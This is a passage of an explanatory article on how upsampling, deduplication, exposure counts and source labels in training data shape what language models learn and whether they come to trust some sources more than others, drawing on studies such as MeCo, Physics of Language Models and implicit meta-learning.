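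Olmo 3's developers also favoured websites by name in midtraining. They ran a separate crawl that started from hand-made lists of scientific, educational and general sites they considered valuable, then used their quality classifier to select the top 2.83% of the collected text. Nearly all of the selected text went into midtraining, where it made up 5% of the mixture, but they used only about 1.7% of the high-quality text available from Common Crawl. An excellent page on a listed site was thus over 50 times as likely to appear in midtraining as an equally good page that only Common Crawl had collected.

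The special crawl favored selected sites, but it gave a page only about one extra exposure, when a high-scoring page could already have had up to seven in pretraining. The extra exposure mattered more for recent pages, because the special crawl ran until June 2025 while the Common Crawl data stopped at the end of 2024. A second crawl, which focused on academic sites and paper repositories, supplied the PDFs that made up 13.6% of pretraining.

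Text seen near the end of training might leave a stronger trace, because the model has less time to forget it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rerunning the 50-billion-token midtraining of a small OLMo 2 model with extra documents inserted. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, picked at random. They compared the resulting model with the Allen Institute's original, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions.

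Documents inserted once, before update 4,000 of about 24,000, raised the probability of each token by an average of about 8.8% soon afterwards, but only 21% of this effect remained by the end. Documents inserted after update 20,000 raised it by about 2.2%, and 82% of that effect remained, so both groups ended with an increase of about 1.8%. The early documents had more effect at first because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls to zero during midtraining.

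In this run, then, placing a document later in training had little effect by itself. The experiment did not compare midtraining with the much longer stage before it, and a different learning-rate schedule could change the result. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models memorize the most near the end of training, so they focused on midtraining when removing text that overlapped with their test questions.

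### How deduplication limits repetition

Deduplication, unlike upsampling, reduces the number of copies of a document. Common Crawl's archives contain many duplicates because it visits many pages repeatedly and many sites copy each other. For Olmo 3, deduplication cut the web data from 38.7 billion documents, collected from 104 crawls and left after basic filtering, to 9.7 billion.

They first calculated a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the text of every document and kept one document for each fingerprint. This removed 67% of the documents. It cannot catch two copies that differ by even one word, so they next looked for near-duplicates using a technique called MinHash. The technique measures the similarity of two documents *A* and *B* by the short sequences of words they contain:

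$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The top of the fraction counts the sequences that appear in both documents, and the bottom counts those that appear in either. If two pages contain 100 different sequences between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash assigns a random number to each sequence and records the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly *J*. A program can repeat this with many sets of random numbers, then compare the resulting short lists to find likely matches. This step removed another 23% of the documents, and a final step cut repeated passages such as menus and footers.

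The developers kept the most recently crawled document from each group of near-duplicates, regardless of the source's reputation. If a museum and a blogger publish almost the same text, the blogger's copy may therefore be the one kept.

Deduplication also determines how much a site gains from frequent visits by the crawler. Suppose a museum's page appears unchanged in 90 crawls and a blogger's page in nine. If a developer deduplicates within each crawl and then combines the crawls, the model trains on the museum's page ten times as often as the blogger's. If the developer deduplicates across all the crawls, one copy of each page remains, and the crawler's preferences affect only whether a page is collected at all.

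FineWeb's developers deduplicated each crawl separately, after finding that deduplicating across all crawls did not improve their models. Olmo 3's developers deduplicated across all crawls, then used a classifier to decide which documents to repeat. Burns argues that well-linked sites make up more of the training data because they appear in more monthly archives. This argument is plausible for a dataset like FineWeb, which can keep a copy of the same page from each crawl, but much weaker for one like Olmo 3's.

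Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication discards information about quality, since earlier research had found that documents with more copies tend to be slightly better. Deduplication also leaves most independent repetition in place. If a hundred newspapers each report a fact in their own words, the documents are too different for MinHash to match, and the model can still be trained on the fact a hundred times.

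### How many exposures a fact needs

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues linked a model's recall of facts to how often those facts appear in its training data, according to a summary in *LLM-Metrics* (2026). Two years later, Liu and colleagues counted documents in OLMo's training data. Researchers can measure how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact by setting the number themselves, as Wei and colleagues did.

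In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), the newest of these studies, Lu and Zhang invented 20,000 people and gave each a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They wrote between 1 and 256 short biographies of each person, varying the wording and order of the sentences, and mixed them into a billion tokens of ordinary web text. They then trained small models from scratch and tested whether the models could complete sentences about these people. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100.

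Lu and Zhang were mainly studying a more efficient way to train models, which does most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers. Models trained this way needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although their general prediction error was only about 2% higher. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends on technical choices unrelated to the fact or its publisher.

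It also depends on the size of the model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that recall followed an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log N + c \log f)}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *f* measures how much the training data covers the topic, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. A larger model can reach the same recall with less coverage. Size and coverage together explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within single families.

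Because the curve is S-shaped, upsampling helps most with facts of middling frequency. GPT-3 was trained on each Wikipedia page about 7.7 times as often as on each page of the filtered crawl. If Lu and Zhang's results applied to GPT-3, a fact with 10 exposures at the crawl's rate would have 77 at Wikipedia's rate, which would raise recall from about 20% to nearly 80%. A fact on only one page would go from 0.44 exposures to 3.4, and the model would probably not learn it either way. GPT-3 has about 4,000 times as many weights as Lu and Zhang's models, so it would need fewer exposures, but the pattern should be similar. A single page on a prestigious site may therefore have little effect unless other pages repeat its facts.

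Banaei and colleagues found no such threshold. They inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the effect on the log-probability of each token grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. One copy made the tokens about 2% more likely on average, and 32 copies made them about twice as likely. The two results are consistent if each exposure slightly raises the probability of the right answer, but the model gives that answer only once it is more probable than the alternatives. Olmo 3's developers limited repetition to seven times because more does little for general performance, but the proportional growth suggests that a model keeps absorbing a text beyond that limit.

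Repeating a source can also affect what a model predicts for similar documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on some scientific papers made other papers, which they had never inserted, about 4% more likely per token. A single exposure to a paper itself added less than this.

Other findings limit how far one can get by counting exposures:

- A model may learn a fact but fail to produce it when a question takes an unfamiliar form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models that had seen facts only as plain statements gave none of them correctly when the request took the form of a list. When 5% of the training facts, none of them among those tested, also appeared in the form of requests, the models got 38% right. Adding more paraphrased statements instead raised the score to only 0.3%.
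- The subject matters as well. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes models that received further training on updated facts. How often a model had encountered a place or person before was the best predictor of whether it learned anything new about them, though even for well-known subjects it tended to forget the new facts again.
- Frequency does not predict every advantage of familiar material. *MemoReason* (2026) compared how well an Olmo 3 model answered questions about real documents and about versions with invented names. Documents with more common names did not show a clearly larger advantage. This tested how well the model used a document placed in front of it, so it is weak evidence against the link between exposure and recall.

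### Removing material instead of repeating it

Developers can also leave material out of training entirely. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The company intended to publish the model's weights and didn't want to give the most advanced hacking abilities to anyone who downloaded them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed the material from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model receives rewards for successful attempts. It kept general programming material.

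Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

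Two things probably limited the effect. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary programming skill, which the model could still learn from the remaining data. And according to Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts could not undo what K3 had already learned. Anyone trying to remove a museum's influence by deleting its website from the data would face a similar problem if other sites had repeated its claims, or if the developers built the new model from an old one. The comparison is limited, however, because Moonshot selected material by subject rather than publisher, and tested a skill rather than recall of facts.

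### What developers disclose

Nobody outside the companies can repeat the Wikipedia calculation for most commercial models, because it requires the size of each source and its share of training. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 entries, each a model or a group of models released together, against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The entries met an average of 8.9 requirements. Only three met the requirement to disclose how the data divides among domains, and none of those three was among the 27 whose developers release the weights but little of the data or code.

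Disclosure has not steadily improved either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's paper on the first LLaMA named its sources and their shares, so its 2.45 passes over Wikipedia are public. The reports on later Llama models give broader categories instead, so readers can't tell whether Meta still upsamples Wikipedia. However, the description of Olmo 3's mixture of domains was full enough to meet the requirement, unlike its predecessor's.

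A low score means only that documentation is missing, whether or not the developer favours particular sites. Islam and Zaman also left out closed models, whose weights are not public. A company could train such a model on museum websites ten times, or not at all, without mentioning it in its published documents.

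## What happens when the source is written into the training text

The standard loss has no term for the publisher, but a publisher's name can still affect what a model learns if the name is part of the text. It usually isn't, because developers routinely discard a document's source, author and date when preparing it for training, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi note in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025). Some researchers have instead kept the source as a source label, a short piece of text attached to a training document naming its origin, such as "en.wikipedia.org". In one experiment, labels let models store about ten times as much from the same number of exposures. But the results so far suggest that labels help mainly by letting a model tell groups of documents apart, and that the named site's reputation matters little.

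### How a model guesses where a text comes from

A document without a label often contains clues to its source. A museum's page may mention the museum, and a Wikipedia article has a recognizable style. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling language models, shows how such clues enter a prediction, using a simplified case in which all the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit:

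$$P(w) = P(\text{Wikipedia}) \times P(w \text{ if Wikipedia}) + P(\text{Reddit}) \times P(w \text{ if Reddit})$$

Here *w* is a possible next token, and every probability takes the text so far into account. The prediction is an average of the predictions for Wikipedia and Reddit, weighted by how likely each source is given the text so far. Suppose that after "Her hair is", the word "red" has a probability of 0.6 in Wikipedia articles and 0.2 in Reddit posts. If the text so far fits both sources equally well, the model should give "red" a probability of 0.4. If a label names Wikipedia as the source, Wikipedia gets all the weight and the probability is 0.6.

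The weights in this average depend on how probable a source is, not how trustworthy. When a text looks like a Reddit thread, a well-trained model predicts what Reddit users would write next, including their mistakes. A few Reddit-like sentences in a prompt can make a model imitate Reddit. Even a model trained without source labels is therefore sensitive to sources in a limited way, through the wording of the text.

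If a document starts with a label naming its source, the model can use that label, along with the earlier tokens, to predict each token. The loss still counts each token once, so any difference in how the model treats text from a museum and text from a blog has to come from what it learns to do with their labels.

Discarding labels has a drawback. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for media literacy in language models, points out that a model seldom processes several documents on the same subject together during training. It could detect that a new document contradicts earlier ones only by using knowledge already in its weights, which isn't clearly tied to its sources. The paper suggests training with labels as a possible remedy.

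### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of source labels when most of the training text is useless. Like Lu and Zhang, they trained models on varied short biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work.

They measured knowledge in bits. A fact with *n* equally likely values carries log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, so a university chosen from 300 carries about 8.2. A complete biography carries

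$$\log_2 67{,}200 + \log_2 200 + \log_2 300 + \log_2 100 + \log_2 263 + 1 \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

for the birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and choice of pronoun. The place of work adds nothing, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. When models trained only on these biographies, they stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100.

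Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of all tokens. The junk was more biographies in the same format, but about people drawn from a pool of 100 million. When the useful biographies covered 200,000 people, the average person in the junk pool appeared only 0.2 times during training, so the models could learn almost nothing about them. Each person in the useful biographies still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times as long.

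The models' knowledge of the people in the useful biographies fell by as much as a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token in front of every useful biography, that knowledge fell only by a factor of 2. The table compares each result with training with 100 exposures to each useful biography and no junk data.

| Other training text | Label on useful biographies | Exposures | Knowledge stored |
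|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 100 | 1 |
| Junk | no | 100 | 1/20 |
| Junk | no | 300 | 1/3 |
| Junk | no | 600 | 2/3 |
| Junk | no | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Junk | yes | 100 | 1/2 |
| Junk | yes | 300 | 1 |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people | no | 100 | 1 |

With 100 exposures to each fact, the label did not undo all the damage from the junk. With 300 exposures, models trained on labelled biographies mixed with junk knew as much as models trained with 100 exposures and no junk.

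In the bookkeeping formula for a page's influence, this changes the effect per exposure. The models saw each useful fact 100 times with or without the label, but stored about ten times as much with it. The loss did not favour the labelled text. A plausible explanation is that each junk biography pulled the weights toward a fact that never came up again, which disturbed what the model had already stored. Junk and useful biographies look the same at the start unless there is a label, which the model can learn to use to handle them differently from the first word.

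The last row of the table supports this explanation. Extra text that kept repeating facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. The harm came from an endless supply of facts that each appeared at most once.

In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and Li add that the benefit also appears if the special token is put on the junk instead of the useful biographies. The models evidently needed only some way to distinguish the two collections. If the label acted as a seal of approval, putting it on the junk should have drawn the model toward the junk. Allen-Zhu and Li consider labelling junk impractical on the real web, because junk comes from so many websites that it has no common name to use as a label.

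"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" compares putting a special token in front of each useful biography to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and concludes that models could discover by themselves which domains are rich in knowledge. However, the experiments used no real domain names. The useful biographies were as fictional as the junk and differed from it only in how often their facts were repeated. By that standard, a propaganda site that repeated the same false claims a hundred times would count as rich in knowledge, while an accurate archive whose records each appeared once would count as junk.

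### Web addresses as labels

The idea of labelling text by source goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 language model trained with codes for source domains so that users could choose a style of output. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether real web addresses help a model learn from ordinary web text. Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

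1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its site's domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document's tokens, because early trials showed that learning to predict the label as well slightly harmed the results.
2. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without labels, so that it also works for users who don't supply one.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion weights on text from DCLM, the filtered web dataset. They then tested the models on ten sets of questions, without labels and with five worked examples before each question.

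| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No labels | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo with domain names | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo with a random string for each domain | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| MeCo with topics written by a language model | 160 billion | 56.6 |
| Domain names throughout, no second stage | 160 billion | 50.3 |

MeCo matched a model trained on 50% more text, which means it used 33% less. The second stage is necessary because a model trained only on labeled text does badly without labels, as the last row shows.

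The improvement averages one percentage point, but more than half of it comes from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science questions, where the score rose by 5.2 points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose by only 0.2 points. The model trained on 240 billion tokens without labels was also better at predicting new text than the MeCo model, even though their test scores were equal. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment. Still, MeCo helped at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and on three datasets, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

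The most direct evidence on authority comes from a test in which Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a meaningless string, always using the same string for the same site. The name "en.wikipedia.org" could in principle help because a model could learn from remarks elsewhere on the web that people trust Wikipedia. From a string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", a model can learn only that certain documents belong together, yet the average score was the same as with real domain names. Labeling documents by topic instead of source worked almost as well. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents.

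Other variations support the same conclusion. Labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", worked less well, probably because they grouped too many unrelated sites together. A version that named only the most common sites and marked the rest as "unknown" also worked less well. The most common 2% of sites supplied 65% of the text, so if the benefit came from recognizing a few famous names, most of it should have remained, but labels for obscure sites also helped.

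This does not prove that a model treats all groups alike. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations and rule out neither. A model might learn from the documents themselves that one group is more useful and prioritize it, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. Or it might organize what it learns by group, regardless of quality. In the first case, a museum's website could gain an advantage, but only through the text on its pages, and a blog with equally useful text could gain the same advantage.

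### Asking questions under a chosen address

Once a model has trained with labels, a user can put a web address before a question. Gao and colleagues tried this with www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and boards.4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts. This time they gave no worked examples, so that the address would have more influence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of questions.

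| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the same model scored 7.3 points higher with the trivia site's address than with the message board's. Addresses can also change the tone of what a model writes. Gao and colleagues had their models write 4,096 short texts and scored them with a program that detects toxic language. With en.wikipedia.org put first, the MeCo model's texts showed several-fold lower toxicity than those of an ordinary model given no address. The address also made the ordinary model's texts less toxic, though the effect was smaller. It may have worked on that model because web pages contain many addresses even when developers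 add no labels.

The address the user types changes which kind of document the model continues. After a trivia site's address, the likely continuation of a question is a correct answer, while after a message board's address it could be a joke. The formula for Wikipedia and Reddit describes the same process, except that here the user supplies the source instead of the model inferring it. The weights are the same whichever address the user types, so the address can't have changed how much the model learned from either site. These results therefore don't show that the model learned more from Wikipedia than from 4chan.

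Even a made-up address with no reputation can have this effect. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of their ten tests, such as www.factquizmaster.com. With these addresses, the MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8. The words in the address were apparently enough to suggest what sort of text should follow.

Anyone who writes a prompt can use a label like this, even if they have no connection to the site. *Steerable by Design* tries to prevent such interference by giving the model information about the desired kind of text through a separate channel that the text itself cannot alter.

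### How much the site's name adds

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi repeated the comparison with different data and a somewhat different method. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They labelled 90% of the text with its page's full address throughout training, with no separate final stage. When given five worked examples before each question, a model trained this way needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

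Without worked examples, the advantage nearly vanished, at 46.9% against 46.7% across nine tests. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) had found something similar with artificial languages generated by fixed rules. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at working out the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, but about equally good with a long one. A possible reason is that a model that always sees the source during training gets less practice at inferring it from a few words.

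Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement. Their version scored 46.7% with worked examples, the same as ordinary training. They suggest that differences in datasets, models and testing software may explain the discrepancy. Two research groups have evidence that including addresses helps, but the size of the gain depends on details that nobody has fully explained.

They also tried a label that expressed quality directly, giving the page's educational grade as a whole number. It didn't help, with an average of 46.6%, and adding the grade to the address removed the address's benefit. The label carried little information because low-scoring pages had already been removed from FineWeb-Edu, leaving only three different grades. In a follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale with two-digit scores, tried other new labels, and tested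 the parts of an address separately.

| Text before each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Only "https://" | 46.6 |
| Only the domain name | 47.2 |
| Only the part after the domain name | 46.9 |
| Quality grade, whole numbers | 46.6 |
| Quality grade, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1 |

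The domain name, which is the part that would identify a museum, accounts for only half of the full address's one-point gain. The rest of the address often describes the individual page, as "Bill_Gates" does at the end of a Wikipedia address, so it can help a model no matter who runs the site. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model can also predict some of the page's words by copying them from this part of the address.

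The row for meaningless tokens is harder to explain with any theory based on reputation. These five tokens were identical on every document, so they carried no information about its source. Yet on these tests, the model trained with them scored only 0.1 points below the one trained with domain names, a difference so small that it could easily change in another run. The model seems to have used the tokens to store an estimate of document quality, since it processed them differently when the documents after them were of high quality.

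Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality, topic or author from a model's internal numbers. Quality was easier to predict in models trained with web addresses or fine-grained quality scores than in the ordinary model. A model trained with addresses therefore seems to represent the difference between good and bad pages more clearly, but this does not show that it gives more weight to what the good pages say.

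Labels can also go at the end of a document, so that the model has to predict them. Placing the address there brought almost no benefit (46.8%). *DebugLM* (2026) uses predicted labels to help developers find and remove the data responsible for bad behaviour. It teaches a model to output, on request, a tag for the training dataset behind an answer.

### Labels for kinds of source and for places

*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) described each document's source in words. This came closer to testing an authority label than using a domain name, which doesn't explicitly indicate authority. A small language model used the document's text and web address to assign the source to a category such as academic, government, media, community or personal. It also described the type of content and how long the information would stay valid. A label might be "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: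 Evergreen".

Li, Cai and Shen trained Gao and colleagues' finished MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens. With the three-part labels, the model averaged 53.48% on ten tests, compared with 51.64% when trained on the same text without labels. They then removed each part of the labels in turn. Removing the source lowered the average by 0.05 points, to 53.43%. The model trained without the source did better on five of the ten tests, worse on four, and equally well on one.

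This is the most direct evidence that naming the kind of publisher adds very little, but two features of the experiment weaken it. The other parts of the label can reveal the source indirectly, since a reference text with permanent value is unlikely to come from a personal feed. The starting model had already trained with domain names, so it may have had little left to learn about different kinds of publisher.

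Li, Cai and Shen put more weight on the results of adding labels to questions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions. The model scored 36.61% with no label. A label describing short-lived opinion from a personal x.com account lowered the score to 34.75%, and one describing long-lasting instructions from an official FAQ raised it to 40.39%. They conclude that the model had learned which sources tend to be reliable.

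That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment changed the source, content and stability at once, so the source might not be responsible for the difference. An official list of questions and answers also closely resembles the test. And as with MeCo's addresses, the labels changed the output of an already trained model. Testing whether a label affects which claims a model accepts would require training it on sources that contradict each other. Other researchers have done this, using random tags to mark reliability.

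Labels are more clearly useful when the right answer depends on the place. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model trained on news from both may give everyone the American answer. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked the models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, repeating each question with a different country named in the prompt.

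Mukherjee and colleagues counted how often a model shifted toward the right answer for both countries. Among models with 1 billion weights, those trained with labels did so for 7.78% of the questions, compared with 6.04% for those trained without. At 3 billion weights, the rates were 24.13% and 21.36%. Labels helped much less than tripling the model's size. In a separate test of how well models predicted news text, the address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full label. When a continent was left out of training, the models predicted its news worse, with or without labels.

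In these experiments, a label ties a fact to the context where it holds but does not make the fact more convincing in general. This could limit a museum's influence. If a model learns a museum's description of an artist together with the museum's web address, it might reproduce that description mainly when a prompt suggests a museum text, and use a different one in response to other prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this.

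### A large model trained with source labels

The models in these experiments were all small by commercial standards, but the Chinese company StepFun has also used source labels to train a larger model, Step 3.5 Flash, which it has released. According to StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion weights, uses 11 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on more than 17 trillion tokens. StepFun began each training example with a label giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source.

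For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun trained the model to predict the label as well as the document. It then removed the label from the loss but kept it in the input, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use it. Gao and colleagues had left the label out of the loss from the start.

StepFun cites earlier research as its reason for using labels and reports no comparison with a model trained without them. The finished base model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, beating a DeepSeek model about three times its size. But StepFun had also collected pages with its own crawler, favoured high-scoring documents and added text chosen because it was dense with facts, any of which could explain the result.

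It is also unclear whether the labels identified individual publishers. StepFun gives examples of the content types and languages but not of the sources. A page from the Whitney Museum might have been labeled with the museum's web address, or only with the name of the collection it came from, such as Common Crawl. A collection name would not help the model distinguish the museum from a blogger whose page was in the same collection.

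## Whether models learn to trust some sources more than others

Several groups have tested whether one exposure to a trusted source affects a model more than one exposure to another source. They finetuned models, which means training existing models further on a small dataset, using sources that contradicted each other. The models learned to favour whichever source had agreed with the rest of the training data. But when another group added the names of famous institutions to documents containing false claims, the model was no more likely to adopt the claims.

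### Two invented news outlets

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied whether language models can use facts from their training data that the prompt doesn't mention. In one experiment, they invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. For the other 20, it contained only the outlets' conflicting accounts.

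An outlet's reliability was the share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with it. Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on this material, then asked it what each of the 20 chatbots does. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
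| 50% | 50% | 60% |

Nothing in the two reports about a test chatbot showed which was right, so the model must have carried over what it had learned from the other 40. But the 92% figure probably overstates how strong the preference was. A model that gave TechNews's version a probability of 0.75 and always gave its most probable answer would match TechNews every time.

The model only had to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get models to behave like the chatbot that the reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive. The same training run also included both the outlets' records and their reports on the test chatbots. A cleaner test would teach a model the sources' records before giving it new claims from each.

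### Random tags with a track record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They measured how far a model internalizes a statement, meaning that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wants to see the tower to go to Rome.

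The researchers chose 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced every name in the questions with a random alias. Separate training documents, called definitions, each linked an alias to a name. For example, in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that represents the source. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not have already learned to treat any of them as reliable or unreliable.

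The training had two stages, followed by a test:

1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. For 1,000 people the definitions carried one tag and were true. For another 1,000 they carried a different tag and were false. A false definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. The reliable tag introduced 320 people and the unreliable tag another 320. All of these definitions were true, and there were no questions to confirm or contradict them.
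3. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, answered questions about people more accurately when the reliable tag had introduced them. This held across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They named the effect implicit meta-learning because the model had learned something about how to learn through ordinary training, without a special algorithm.

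The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so it had apparently memorized them equally well, and the only difference was how much it relied on each kind afterwards. Since it also saw both kinds equally often, the tag must have changed how much each exposure affected the model. This is the clearest evidence that the strong claim about trusted sources can be true of a language model.

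Several things made the effect stronger or weaker:

- **Reliability of the tags.** When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. The gap widened as they became more informative. With tags that were 95% dependable, the model internalized false definitions from the reliable tag more than true ones from the unreliable tag, even though the training questions showed which were false.
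- **Model size.** Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew from there. Part of the reason may be that small models don't know enough about Socrates to notice a false definition.
- **Batch size.** A batch is the set of examples that the training program averages before each update. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it practically vanished when one batch held the whole dataset. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else in the experiment.
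- **Word order.** The effect generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which may explain this.

The first stage also showed that the model did not fully distrust the false definitions. It was slightly less accurate with false definitions than with no definitions, so it must have learned some of them despite the evidence against them.

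Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. It appeared weakly in a tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles, and also in an image classifier, where a pattern of pixels served as the tag. The evidence is weaker for T5, which has a different design. The researchers count it as a replication in the main text, but acknowledge in the appendix that one result is hard to interpret and another shows no effect.

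In a more direct test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than in the earlier test. But the model did better on aliases whose definitions had a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. When they trained the model on everything in a single stage, it did better with the reliable tag than with the unfamiliar one.

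If the two-stage result is not a fluke, the model mainly learned to discount the source with a bad record, and it trusted a source with a good record no more than one with no record. If the same held for websites, models would discount known junk sites but trust a museum no more than an unknown blogger. One odd result from one test is too little to support a general conclusion, but it shows that a gap in trust between two sources doesn't necessarily mean the model gives extra trust to the better one.

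### Why a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right. The first, gradient alignment, is about what happens during an update. As in Pruthi and colleagues' formula for influence, training on a definition improves answers to the related questions if both call for similar changes to the weights. The researchers measured this similarity as

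$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(g(D_i),\,g(Q_{ij})\big)$$

where *g(D<sub>i</sub>)* is the change that definition *i* calls for, *g(Q<sub>ij</sub>)* is the change that question *j* about the same alias calls for, *n* is the number of definitions and *k* the number of questions for each. The cosine is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed.

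They calculated this for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. Definitions with the reliable tag were already better aligned with their questions and would have produced larger changes in the model. The first stage had therefore prepared the model so that one update on a reliable-looking definition would improve later answers more than one update on another definition.

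It is less clear why training would produce this effect. Earlier research suggests that training in small batches favours weights for which different batches call for similar changes. True definitions are easier for the model to line up with their questions than false ones, so this tendency could act mostly on the true ones. The tendency should weaken as batches grow, and the effect did weaken with larger batches. But accuracy also fell overall, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not treat this as proof.

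The second explanation, selective retrieval, concerns how the model answers questions. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places in its weights. During the first stage, it would learn to retrieve definitions from the places that hold reliable ones, because that helps it answer the training questions. New definitions would then end up in the same places as old ones with the same tag, and the model would still retrieve only from the places that had been useful before.

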